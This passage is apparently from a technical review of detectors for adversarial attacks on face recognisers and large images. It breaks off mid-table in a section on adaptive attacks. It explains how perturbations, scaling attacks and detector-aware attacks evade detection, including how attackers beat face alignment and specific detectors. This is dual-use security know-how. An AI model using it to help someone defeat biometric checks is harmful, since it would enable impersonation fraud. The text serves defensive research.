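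They also kept the detector separate from the discriminator. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, so a detector in that role would have to catch perturbations designed to escape it. When they used the discriminator as the detector, accuracy fell to 50%.

Across six attacks, FaceGuard was 99.81% accurate on LFW, 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ. On LFW, it wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 clean faces and missed 46 of 54,984 attacked ones. If 1 face in 1,000 were adversarial, about a quarter of the faces it flagged would be adversarial, a higher share than for most detectors. Of the 46 missed faces, 44 came from an attack that warps the shape of the face instead of adding noise. FaceGuard also tended to misclassify faces in extreme poses and faces partly hidden by hats.

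The FFHQ result does not apply to 1024 by 1024 images, because Deb and colleagues shrank every face to 160 by 160, leaving about 1/41 of an FFHQ portrait's pixels. Their attacks also changed the images fairly strongly. Structural similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.83 for FGSM and 0.91 for DeepFool. A minimum-norm attack usually changes an image much less, and Deb and colleagues found smaller perturbations harder to detect.

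### SPAD's artificial noise

Wang, Xian and colleagues propose a detector, later known as SPAD, that needs no attacks for training and no access to a face recogniser. They add noise to half of a set of real faces and train XceptionNet to tell the two halves apart. The noise comes in three patterns. The first changes each pixel independently, and the second changes small blocks of pixels together. The third adds soft-edged patches of colour around the eyes, nose and mouth, where GAN-based attacks make most of their changes.

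Each noise pattern helps with different attacks. Training with independent pixel noise alone gave an AUROC of 0.996 for FGSM and 0.645 for TIM, while block noise alone gave 0.814 for FGSM and 0.989 for TIM. The size of the blotches in the training noise therefore has to match the attack. This could cause trouble when images are resized, because a perturbation made at 112 by 112 and enlarged to 1024 by 1024 has blotches about nine pixels wide.

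SPAD also changes how XceptionNet reaches its decision. The network normally averages its findings over the whole image, so a small altered patch may have little effect. SPAD instead scores each cell of a 7 by 7 grid separately and uses the most suspicious score. This helps detect local changes, but larger images would need a new threshold. If each cell of a clean face had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, a 49-cell grid would flag about 5% of clean faces. A 1024 by 1024 portrait with cells of the same size in pixels would have 784 cells, and about 54% of clean faces would be flagged.

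On LFW, SPAD's AUROC was at least 0.997 against eight gradient-based attacks with a budget of 5. On CelebA-HQ, it ranged from 0.917 to 0.997. Wang, Xian and colleagues suggest that CelebA-HQ is harder because of its high resolution and varied backgrounds, but they resized both sets to 256 by 256, so the detector received the same number of pixels. The difference is more likely due to fine detail. Faces cropped from LFW's 250-pixel-wide photographs have to be enlarged, which makes them look smooth and added noise easier to detect, while CelebA-HQ portraits are shrunk from 1024 by 1024 and stay sharp.

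Training a classifier on random noise may also make it flag harmless noise as an attack. For example, the grain in a portrait taken in a dim room could resemble SPAD's independent pixel noise.

### How Perturbation Forgery makes training data

Perturbation Forgery, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, combines real and artificial noise. Its developers generate 1,000 FGSM perturbations and turn each one into a long list of numbers. They then compute the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly every pair of pixel values varies together. For each batch of training images, they shift both at random:

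μᵢ = μ + αᵢmᵢ, Σᵢ = Σ + βᵢVᵢ.

Here mᵢ is a random vector, Vᵢ is a random matrix, and αᵢ and βᵢ are small random numbers that set the size of the shift. The program draws noise from a normal distribution with the shifted mean and covariance, so the noise distribution differs slightly between batches.

GAN- and diffusion-based attacks mostly alter edges and prominent objects, so training on noise spread over the whole image would prepare a detector poorly for them. The program therefore multiplies the noise by a mask. Two networks mark the areas that stand out or that most influence a classifier's decision, and an edge filter keeps only the points with sharp changes in brightness. The program adds the remaining noise to half of the images in the batch, and XceptionNet learns to distinguish the noisy images from the rest.

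On ImageNet100, the edge filter raised the AUROC for detecting Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model, from 0.55 to 0.92. EPS-AD, which did very well against fixed-budget attacks, had an AUROC of 0.15 against Diff-PGD, so it usually rated the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. A diffusion-based attack can produce images to which EPS-AD's own diffusion model assigns a very high probability.

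The paper supports the method with a theorem. If no attack changes a pixel value by more than ε, the noise distributions of any two attacks lie within 2ε of each other, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. The developers conclude that shifting one attack's distribution enough times will cover all the others. But the proof relies on each attack's noise lying within ε of no noise at all. Clean images and harmless camera noise therefore fall inside the same region, so the theorem can't explain why the detector tells them apart from attacks, and the evidence for the method comes from its test results.

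### Noise too large for one graphics processor

The covariance matrix limits the size of image for which this method can model noise directly. An image with d pixel values needs a matrix with d² entries, each taking four bytes at 32-bit precision.

| Image size | Pixel values | Memory for the full covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 38 MB |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 155 GB |
| 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | 40 TB |

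*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* reports that a single graphics processor could not model noise for whole CelebA-HQ portraits, even after they were shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. The developers instead modelled noise for 32 by 32 pieces and joined several samples to cover each image. A 256 by 256 image needs 64 pieces, and a 1024 by 1024 image would need 1,024.

Joining pieces of noise removes the memory problem, but because each piece is drawn separately, the training noise can't form a pattern wider than 32 pixels and may change abruptly where two pieces meet. An eye in a 1024 by 1024 portrait can be 120 pixels wide, so a smooth colour change across the whole eye would be unlike anything in the training noise.

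A program may not need to build the full matrix. A matrix estimated from 1,000 perturbations can describe at most 999 independent directions of variation, and a program can sample from the same distribution by mixing the stored perturbations with random weights. Storing them would take only as much memory as 1,000 of EPS-AD's reference vectors. Memory alone need not rule out full-size noise, though the random shift Vᵢ would need a similar shortcut. However, 999 directions are few for an image with over three million values.

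### Results on face attacks

The next table compares AUROC on face attacks. TIPIM is a gradient-based attack that hides a person's identity. Adv-Sticker, Adv-Glasses and Adv-Mask place adversarial patterns on objects worn on the face, and AMT-GAN transfers makeup from another photograph.

| Attack | Faces | Perturbation Forgery | SPAD | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPIM | LFW, 112 × 112 | 0.9885 | 0.9256 | 0.9647 |
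| Adv-Sticker | LFW, 112 × 112 | 0.9999 | 0.9975 | 0.9462 |
| Adv-Glasses | LFW, 112 × 112 | 0.9999 | 0.9244 | 0.9260 |
| Adv-Mask | LFW, 112 × 112 | 0.9999 | 0.9863 | 0.9578 |
| Adv-Makeup | Makeup, 256 × 256 | 0.9762 | 0.9657 | – |
| AMT-GAN | CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 | 0.9216 | 0.8969 | – |

Perturbation Forgery did best on every attack, but its weakest result was on CelebA-HQ, the only one of these datasets with 1024 by 1024 originals. If clean and attacked scores follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to catching about 64% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. AMT-GAN appeared only in the CelebA-HQ test, so the table can't show whether the attack or the photographs made detection harder.

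SPAD's result for TIPIM on LFW is also lower here than in its original paper, where the AUROC was 1.00. The original test used larger faces (256 by 256 rather than 112 by 112) and a larger budget (5 rather than 4). The difference is consistent with the finding that fixed-budget attacks are easier to detect in larger images, but the larger budget would also have made the attack easier to detect. None of the face attacks was a minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

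### Moving a detector to larger images

Perturbation Forgery also trained a detector on 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on ImageNet100 images resized to 256 by 256. Its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.43 across nine attacks, slightly worse than guessing. Training on both datasets raised the AUROC to at least 0.99.

In a further test, the developers estimated the noise distribution from CIFAR-10 but added the resulting noise to ImageNet100 pictures for training. The AUROC was again about 0.99. Noise modelled on small images therefore worked well, and the detector failed only when its training data lacked clean pictures like those in the test.

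This failure probably isn't due to image size alone. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 differ in content and sharpness, and Wang, Xian and colleagues report that SPAD trained on LFW fails on CelebA-HQ even though both sets were 256 by 256. A developer who wants to check 1024 by 1024 portraits will probably need clean portraits of that size from a similar source. Joint training covered only sizes 32 and 256, so it is no evidence that the detector would work at 1024.

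Another approach describes every image, whatever its size, with the same short list of measurements. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 51. Nine describe the frequency spectrum, 39 describe how brightness changes across the image, two describe edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a set of clean images. A classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then decides whether the image is adversarial. At 1024 by 1024, the classifier would still receive 51 numbers, while a Fourier-spectrum detector would receive more than three million.

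When Yang and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 86% to 99.6%. The lowest figure came from training on Carlini-Wagner and testing on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. A detector that uses a fixed number of measurements may not transfer between image sizes, because their values change with size. A shrunken portrait has sharper edges relative to its width and a different spectrum, so the classifier would probably need training at the new size.

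### The IJCB 2025 challenge

Developers usually test their own detectors and know which attacks to expect. A 2025 competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics used a private test set instead. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results. The organisers, the Portuguese company Youverse and the University of Coimbra, gave teams clean faces from CelebA and LFW and versions altered by ten attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Teams could use no other training data.

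The private set contained good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. The organisers attacked them with four methods. PI-FGSM, which adds noise in local patches, was also among the ten training attacks. The other three were new to the teams. SI-FGSM computes gradients on several scaled versions of the image, another method manipulates the most significant bits of pixel values, and grid occlusion draws black lines across the face.

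The last column of the table shows the share of flags that would be genuine if 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | AUROC | Genuine flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 | 2.8% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 | 0.6% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 | 17.5% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 | 0.7% |
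| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 | – |

The winner, BioLab-0, was a small convolutional network called PerturbationNet. Its small filters pick up fine detail. Some are dilated, meaning they sample pixels spaced apart to cover a wider area with the same number of weights. The team trained the network to identify the attack used on each image, then added up the scores for all ten attacks to decide whether the image was adversarial. Tremoço and colleagues think this training task helped the network recognise new attacks.

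BioLab-1 used almost the same network, with a different training time and threshold. Its AUROC was nearly as high, but it flagged about five times as many clean images. A threshold chosen on celebrity photographs may work poorly on visa photographs, and AUROC doesn't measure this. Where attacks are rare, third-placed Team-Roma would be more useful than the winner because, although it missed more attacks, a much larger share of the images it flagged would be real attacks.

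Grid occlusion was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUROC on it was only 0.773, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors scored above 0.93. Team-Roma still reached 0.9888 overall because grid images were rare in the test. When the clean images are the same for every attack, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each attack, weighted by how common the attack is. Grid images can therefore have made up no more than about 5% of the attacked images. If all four attacks had been equally common, Team-Roma's overall AUROC could not have exceeded 0.943.

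Grid occlusion draws black lines across a face, which a person would notice, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. It still made the competition's face recognisers fail to match the right person in 54% to 73% of attempts. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) reports that both grid lines and bit manipulation consistently defeated biometric systems. This is true of the recognisers, but the best detectors caught almost all of the bit manipulation.

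The winning AUROC of 0.9995 is limited evidence about detection in large images. The private test included no minimum-norm attacks, although the training data did, and Tremoço and colleagues don't state the size of the images. The training faces were probably no more than 250 pixels a side, the size of LFW's photographs. The visa-style photographs may have been larger, but the organisers made the attacks against ArcFace, which normally takes 112 by 112 crops.

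### A detector for remote-sensing images

Satellite and aerial photographs can be much larger than portraits, and attacking enough of them to train a detector takes time. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting High-Resolution Adversarial Images with Few-Shot Deep Learning*, propose a detector for remote sensing that needs only 1,000 adversarial examples. They count how often each size of pixel change occurs in these examples and fit separate distributions for smooth and textured regions, because attacks affect them differently. During training, they add new noise from these distributions to clean pictures each time, which makes the noise harder for the network to memorise.

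The network receives a picture's JPEG error instead of the picture itself. This error is the difference between the picture and a copy that has been compressed as a JPEG and then decompressed. Taking the difference removes most of the visible content and leaves mainly the fine detail that compression disturbs. In a test with FGSM at a budget of 2, a network trained on ordinary pixels could not tell clean from attacked pictures, but the same network trained on JPEG errors could. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so computing the error takes time proportional to the number of pixels and would add little at 1024 by 1024.

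| Attack | 1,000 real examples plus artificial noise | Best of three detectors trained on 25,000 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Repeated FGSM, budget 2 | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| DeepFool | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.1% | 95.0% |

These are accuracies, so the Carlini-Wagner result means that the detector was wrong about 9% of images.

The strength of the training attack mattered here, as it did for faces. A detector trained on FGSM with a budget of 8 caught 3.2% of attacks with a budget of 2, while one trained on a budget of 2 caught 99.9% of attacks with a budget of 8. Training on budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 together gave at least 98.5% accuracy on each.

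JPEG errors could also mislead the detector. Most photographs start out as JPEG files, and compressing such a file again leaves a characteristic error that any edit disturbs. If the clean test pictures were unedited JPEG files, the detector may partly have learned to recognise edited pictures, including ones that had only been sharpened or resized.

Despite the title, Zhao and colleagues don't give the size of their images in pixels or name the dataset. The networks they trained, such as ResNet-34, usually take 224 by 224 inputs. Their results show that a detector can learn from few attacks, but not how well it works on a full-size satellite photograph.

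## Cropping, resizing and tiling before detection

Most face recognisers cut the face out of a 1024 by 1024 photograph and shrink the crop to about 112 by 112 pixels, which removes some perturbations and leaves others almost unchanged. A detector can check either the photograph or the shrunken crop. The photograph contains more evidence of tampering, but it has 84 times as many values as the crop, and some of its perturbations would not affect the recogniser.

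### From photograph to embedding

The system first runs a face detector, which finds faces rather than attacks. It then locates five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It computes the rotation, shift and scaling that bring these landmarks closest to fixed positions in a template. Applying this transformation gives an upright crop of standard size, which the recogniser turns into an embedding.

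In the 256 by 256 portraits that Parlayıcı and colleagues used, the aligned crop covered a region about 199 pixels wide. In a 1024 by 1024 version of the same portrait, the region would be about 796 pixels wide and cover roughly 60% of the image. Resizing it to 112 pixels wide would shrink it about sevenfold in each direction, so each pixel of the crop would correspond to about 50 pixels of the portrait.

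### What averaging removes

Suppose the system shrinks four neighbouring pixels, all with the value 100, to one. Area scaling averages them, while nearest-neighbour scaling keeps one, here the first, and ignores the rest.

| Perturbation | Pixel values | Average of all four | First pixel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine | 108, 92, 108, 92 | 100 | 108 |
| Coarse | 108, 108, 108, 108 | 108 | 108 |
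| One pixel | 108, 100, 100, 100 | 102 | 108 |

Averaging removes the fine perturbation completely and keeps all of the coarse one. If each of 50 pixels instead moves up or down by 8 steps at random, the average typically moves by 8/√50, or about 1.1 steps.

An attacker who knows about the averaging can avoid this loss. Every pixel in a block has the same effect on the block's average, so an attack that follows the gradient through the resizing moves them all in the same direction, and the full 8 steps reach the recogniser.

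*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that extra pixels don't make an attack easier if the classifier averages b by b blocks of a large image and passes the result to a classifier for small images. Averaging reduces a perturbation with an L2 size of bε to at most ε, so the attack can succeed only if the small-image classifier is vulnerable to a perturbation of that size. The large image has b² times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel is the same for a perturbation of size bε on the large image as for one of size ε on the small image.

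The square-root rule, by which larger images need less change per pixel, doesn't apply to a recogniser that first averages the photograph down to 112 by 112. An attacker must change each pixel about as much as in a small image, but over many more pixels. In the toy model of detectability, that would make the attack easier to detect in the photograph than in the 112 by 112 crop. But the perturbation would also vary slowly, over distances of about seven pixels, so a detector trained on pixel-to-pixel noise might miss it.

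### Attacks hidden in the pixels that resizing keeps

Some resizing methods make a different attack possible. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) study images that look ordinary at full size but turn into another picture when a program shrinks them. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation Δ of a source image S that produces a chosen target T:

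minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

An attacker can make an image turn into a different one when it is shrunk, because many resizing programs ignore most of the pixels. The attacker changes only the pixels the program uses, and these are too sparse for a person to notice. A photograph of Anna could become a photograph of Carla, and a detector that checked only the shrunken image would find an ordinary portrait of Carla with no adversarial noise.

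The attack leaves a trace in the full-size photograph because the altered pixels lie at regular intervals, which produces peaks at predictable places in the Fourier spectrum. If a program shrinks the photograph to 112 pixels a side, the peaks lie 112 frequency positions apart. Quiring and colleagues' best detector looked for these peaks and made no errors on ImageNet photographs when the attack replaced the whole shrunken image.

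Small local changes were harder to detect. When the attack added only a small black square, most methods that compared whole images did no better than chance, because nearly all of the image was unchanged. Two methods that compared images patch by patch were about 76% accurate, which means they caught about 53% of attacks, given equal numbers of clean and attacked images and false positive rates of 1% to 2%. A spectrum-based method was 90% accurate, which means it caught about 81%.

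Preventing these attacks is easier than detecting them. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) recommends antialiasing, which blurs the image as it shrinks so that every pixel contributes to the smaller image. It reports that antialiasing eliminated the attack and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. Face alignment may also make the attack harder, because the pixels the program uses depend on where it places the landmarks.

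### Attacks that meet a different face detector

The success of ordinary adversarial perturbations also depends on how the system prepares the photograph. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested this on 3,000 CelebA-HQ portraits of 300 people at 1024 by 1024 pixels. They made evasion attacks with one face detector or resizing method and tested them with another, keeping the same recogniser, ArcFace, throughout.

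The study compared seven face detectors, four resizing methods and three attacks: MI-FGSM, LowKey and TIP-IM. MI-FGSM repeats FGSM and carries momentum from one step to the next. LowKey also optimises a blurred copy of the image. TIP-IM uses other people's faces as targets and randomly rotates and shifts the image during the attack.

The table shows the share of LowKey images that evaded recognition for some of the face detectors.

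| Face detector used by the attacker | System uses MTCNN | System uses RetinaFace | System uses Dlib | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 96% | 66% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 100% | 95% | 64% |
| Dlib | 53% | 48% | 100% | 23% |
| Centerface | 58% | 53% | 80% | 22% |

Switching between MTCNN and RetinaFace had little effect on the attack, because they crop faces in similar ways. Dlib and Centerface crop quite differently from most of the other detectors. But in Croft and colleagues' comparison for Centerface, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

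The success rates understate some of the changes. The average similarity between the embeddings of a LowKey image and its original was −0.58 when the attacker and the system both used MTCNN. The average rose to +0.56 when the system used Dlib instead, yet 96% of the images still counted as successful attacks. The match threshold differed between systems, so similarity is probably a better measure of how much of the attack remained.

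The choice of resizing method usually made little difference. LowKey images made with area scaling had a similarity of −0.59 when the system also used area scaling and −0.48 when it used nearest-neighbour. One likely reason is that Croft and colleagues applied antialiasing where relevant, so most of their methods averaged pixels in similar ways.

The one large exception was MI-FGSM images made through nearest-neighbour scaling. They had a similarity of 0.99 under the other three scaling methods, so the attack had almost no effect. This fits the one-pixel row of the averaging example, but the attack was also weak, with a similarity of 0.87, when the system itself used nearest-neighbour scaling.

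A perturbation can also weaken its own effect by moving the face detector's box. In the main tests, Croft and colleagues kept the box from the clean portrait. When they ran MTCNN again on the attacked portraits, LowKey's similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attacker and the system used the same face detector.

An unusual face detector is still not a dependable defence. LowKey's success against a system using OpenCV rose from 66% to 90% when Croft and colleagues designed the attack to work across several face detectors and resizing methods.

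The strength of these attacks is uncertain. The paper gives budgets of 8 and 12 steps but reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels. If that ratio compares attacked portraits with clean ones, it implies a typical change of about 60 steps, well over either budget. The study also left out landmark alignment, which most deployed recognisers use.

### The same perturbation after alignment

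Parlayıcı and colleagues tested alignment directly by passing the same attacked portrait files through two pipelines. One shrank the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size, as many research papers do. The other found the facial landmarks, aligned the face and cropped it. For each pipeline and recogniser, they set the match threshold to accept 1% of pairs of different people.

The researchers made each attack's images against three of four standard recognisers and tested them on the fourth. They also tested images from MI-FGSM and from their own attack on three newer recognisers that the attacker had not used. Their attack varies the perturbation budget across the image and concentrates it on the face.

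| Attack | Recognisers | Evades after shrinking the whole photograph | Evades after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Four standard | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Variable budget | Four standard | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Three newer | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Variable budget | Three newer | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| TIP-IM, made on the aligned crop | Four standard | 17.8% | 42.9% |

The first four rows are for perturbations made on the whole photograph. Both attacks did worse after alignment, on both the standard recognisers and the newer ones. TIP-IM attacks the aligned crop and then pastes the result back into the photograph. It did better after alignment, so alignment does not weaken every perturbation. Each attack worked best in the pipeline it was designed for.

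To find the cause, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the alignment steps one at a time. Cropping the photograph lowered the success rate of the MI-FGSM attack by 4.7 percentage points, rotation lowered it by 1.5, and resampling the face at a different scale and in different positions lowered it by 26.6. The attack had also shifted the landmarks slightly, which raised its success rate by 1.8 points.

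Resampling affects MI-FGSM so much because the attack's perturbation is fine-grained. Shrinking a portrait from 256 to 112 pixels a side samples it at points about 2.3 pixels apart. If those points move, the recogniser receives a different pattern from the one the attacker designed. Shifting them by half their spacing, without changing the scale or crop, cut MI-FGSM's success against one recogniser from 66% to 10.5%. The same shift reduced the variable-budget attack's success by at most 3.5 percentage points.

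Parlayıcı and colleagues then made the MI-FGSM perturbation coarser by designing it at 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it to 256 by 256. The average loss from the half-sample shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2.

The success of coarse perturbations still depended on scale. Against one recogniser, the variable-budget attack succeeded 95% of the time when the face in the crop was the size the attacker had expected, but 71% of the time when it was 1.28 times as large. That is about the difference in face size between the two pipelines on these portraits.

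These results explain why alignment can matter more than the choice between bilinear and bicubic scaling. Those two methods differ in how much weight they give each nearby pixel, while alignment also changes which part of the face each output pixel represents and how large the face is. Nearest-neighbour scaling is different because it can ignore most of the pixels.

An attacker can prepare for alignment too. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included both pipelines in the attack, MI-FGSM's success rate after alignment rose from 24.4% to 74.6%.

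The portraits in these tests were 256 by 256, including CelebA-HQ portraits that were originally 1024 by 1024. At 1024 by 1024, an antialiased resize would average about 50 pixels into one instead of about three, so fine perturbations should be even less effective. The study measured how well the attacks worked, not how easily a detector could find them.

### Choosing where to check

The main reason to check the crop is that it is the recogniser's only input, so any perturbation that changes the embedding must change the crop, either by altering its pixels or by moving the landmarks. Checking the crop also takes little computation and avoids flagging perturbations that cropping and resizing have already removed. However, fixed-budget attacks tend to be harder to detect in small images, and a successful scaling attack may leave nothing suspicious in the crop.

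Checking the full photograph preserves fine noise, the traces of scaling attacks and anything outside the face. It can also reveal failed attacks, which may help a bank looking for repeated fraud attempts. But if the system only needs to prevent wrong matches, rejecting a customer over a perturbation that had no effect would achieve little.

A third option is to check the embedding. This takes the least computation, but a successful impersonation produces an embedding close to the victim's, so a single embedding may look normal. The detector would need a second embedding for comparison, for example from a slightly different crop. This comparison could detect fine perturbations like MI-FGSM's, since moving the sampling points was enough to undo most of them, but it would be more likely to miss coarse ones.

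Checking both the photograph and the crop would cover more attacks than either check alone. The developer should also design test attacks against the pipeline the system will use. Otherwise, the reported detection rate may mostly measure how well the system detects attacks that would have failed anyway.

### Shrinking, sampling and scanning

Many detectors accept only small images, so a developer who wants to check a full photograph has to shrink it or divide it into tiles. For a detector that takes 256 by 256 images, a 1024 by 1024 photograph divides into 16 tiles without overlap.

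| Method | Passes through the detector | Pixels checked at full detail | Finds a change confined to one tile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the photograph | 1 | None | Only if the change survives shrinking |
| Sample 4 tiles at random | 4 | 25% | At most 25% of the time |
| Scan all 16 tiles | 16 | 100% | If the detector recognises it |

Sampling tiles works best for perturbations that cover the whole photograph, because every tile then contains part of them. It works poorly for an altered patch around one eye, unless the developer always includes tiles that cover the eyes.

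Scanning 16 tiles with a convolutional network takes about as much computation as processing the whole photograph at once. With full self-attention, tiling takes much less computation because the network compares patches only within each tile, which cuts the number of comparisons to one-sixteenth. The system can also process one tile at a time, so it needs only enough memory for a 256 by 256 image. But the detector can't compare distant parts of the photograph.

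### False alarms from many tiles

As with the cells of SPAD's grid, each of the 16 tiles gives a clean photograph another chance to cause a false alarm. If each tile has a false positive rate of 1% and the tiles are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 14.9%.

To keep the rate for the whole photograph at 1%, the rate for each tile has to be

1 − 0.99^(1/16) ≈ 0.063%,

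or about one false alarm per 1,600 clean tiles. Tiles from one photograph are not really independent, since a noisy camera can raise the scores of all of them together. The combined rate could then be well below 15%. A developer can avoid having to assume independence by recording the highest tile score from each of several thousand clean photographs and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile.

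A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. Suppose clean tile scores follow a normal distribution and an attack on one tile raises its score by three standard deviations. A detector that checked only that tile would catch 75% of these attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If it scanned all 16 tiles and kept the false positive rate for the whole photograph at 1%, it would catch 42%.

The detector could use the average tile score instead of the highest. The next table compares the two methods at a 1% false positive rate per photograph, again with independent tiles.

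| Score for the photograph | Attack raises one tile by 3 standard deviations | Attack raises every tile by 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tile score | 42% caught | 19% caught |
| Average tile score | 6% caught | 95% caught |

The highest tile score is better for detecting local attacks, while the average is better for weak attacks spread across the photograph. A system could use both, with a stricter threshold for each than it would use for one alone.

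### HiDA-Net

Detectors of AI-generated images already use full-resolution tiles. *No Pixel Left Behind* (Mu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, HiDA-Net. Detecting generated images differs from detecting adversarial examples because a generator usually produces the whole picture and can leave traces throughout it, while an adversarial attack makes a small change to a picture that may otherwise be real.

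Mu and colleagues explain the loss from shrinking in terms of frequencies. An ideal resize from 1024 to 224 pixels a side keeps only the lowest 22% of frequencies in each direction, or about 5% of the spectrum. A 224 by 224 crop also keeps about 5% of the photograph's pixels, but it preserves the fine detail in that area.

HiDA-Net divides the image into 224 by 224 tiles that overlap just enough to cover every pixel. A 1024 by 1024 image needs five tiles in each direction, or 25 in total. The same large network processes each tile and a shrunken copy of the whole image, which makes 26 passes. A smaller network then combines the results into one score, so the developer needs only one threshold per image, and the network can learn how to weigh evidence from different tiles.

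On GenImage, a collection of real and generated pictures, accuracy rose with the number of tiles.

| Tiles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.1% | 93.3% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% |

Four tiles gave most of the improvement, but many of GenImage's generated images are only 256 or 512 pixels a side, so four tiles cover a large part of them. Four tiles would cover less than a fifth of a 1024 by 1024 image, and an adversarial patch could easily lie outside the tiles.

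Mu and colleagues also tested HiDA-Net on about 50,000 larger pictures, some as large as 64 million pixels. Its average accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 60.7% for TextureCrop, which selects a limited number of crops and averages their scores. The two systems used different networks, so covering the whole image may not explain all of the difference. For pictures more than 5,000 pixels along the longer side, HiDA-Net was only slightly more accurate, at 69.8% compared with 69.5%. Mu and colleagues say HiDA-Net's main limitation is that it processes large images slowly.

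## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

A detector that catches nearly every ordinary attack may catch almost none from an attacker who knows how it works. Researchers using such adaptive attacks evaded most of the detectors they tested, usually with changes too small to see. Falcon, the most accurate detector in one recent comparison, caught 92.5% of ordinary PGD attacks on faces but only about 62% of adaptive ones. There is little evidence that larger images protect the defender, and a slow detector usually burdens the defender more than the attacker.

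### What ordinary tests leave out

An ordinary attack such as PGD is designed only to fool the classifier, so it does nothing to avoid disturbing the image's frequency spectrum or reconstruction error. Yang and colleagues report that FeatureLens, which reduces each image to 51 measurements, was 97.8% to 99.75% accurate when they trained and tested it on the same attack. None of the four attacks they used is designed to keep those measurements normal. An attacker who held all 51 constant would still be almost as free to change the image, because a 1024 by 1024 image has 3,145,728 values.

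Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has a complete copy of it, including its weights. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the developer trained it, but not the weights or the exact training data. Most published detection rates were measured against zero-knowledge attackers.

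### The 2017 results

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Attackers with full knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Six were also much less effective than their developers had believed against a strong attack not designed to evade them.

The table shows results for four of the detectors on MNIST. The last column shows how much larger an informed attacker's perturbation had to be, in L2 norm, than one against an unprotected classifier.

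| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Extra perturbation needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an added "adversarial" class | 98.5% | 10% |
| Separate network trained on attacks | 98% | 13% |
| 3 by 3 blur | 80% (false label removed) | None |
| Dropout randomisation | 75% | 80% |

Dropout randomisation runs the network about 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flags images whose predictions vary. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of ordinary attacks, and evading it took about five times as much perturbation as attacking the unprotected network. The changes needed to evade it were still invisible, at roughly 5 levels per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they had not completely broken.

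An initial adaptive attack on this detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. A high detection rate in an adaptive test may therefore mean only that the attack was poor.

Meng and Chen expected MagNet to generalise across attacks because they had not trained it on any particular one, but they claimed security only against attackers who did not know its weights. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked it without knowing its weights and succeeded on 99% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.30 without MagNet to 0.45 with it, or from about 1.4 to 2.1 steps per value.

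### A detector that relied on larger images

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) later introduced Orthogonal-PGD, an attack that other researchers now use as a standard test for detectors. They applied it to four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They gave the attacker perfect knowledge and required each image to receive a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error.

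The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector at a 5% false positive rate. The perturbation budget was about 2.5 steps.

| Detector | Images | Success in the developers' tests | Success in the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
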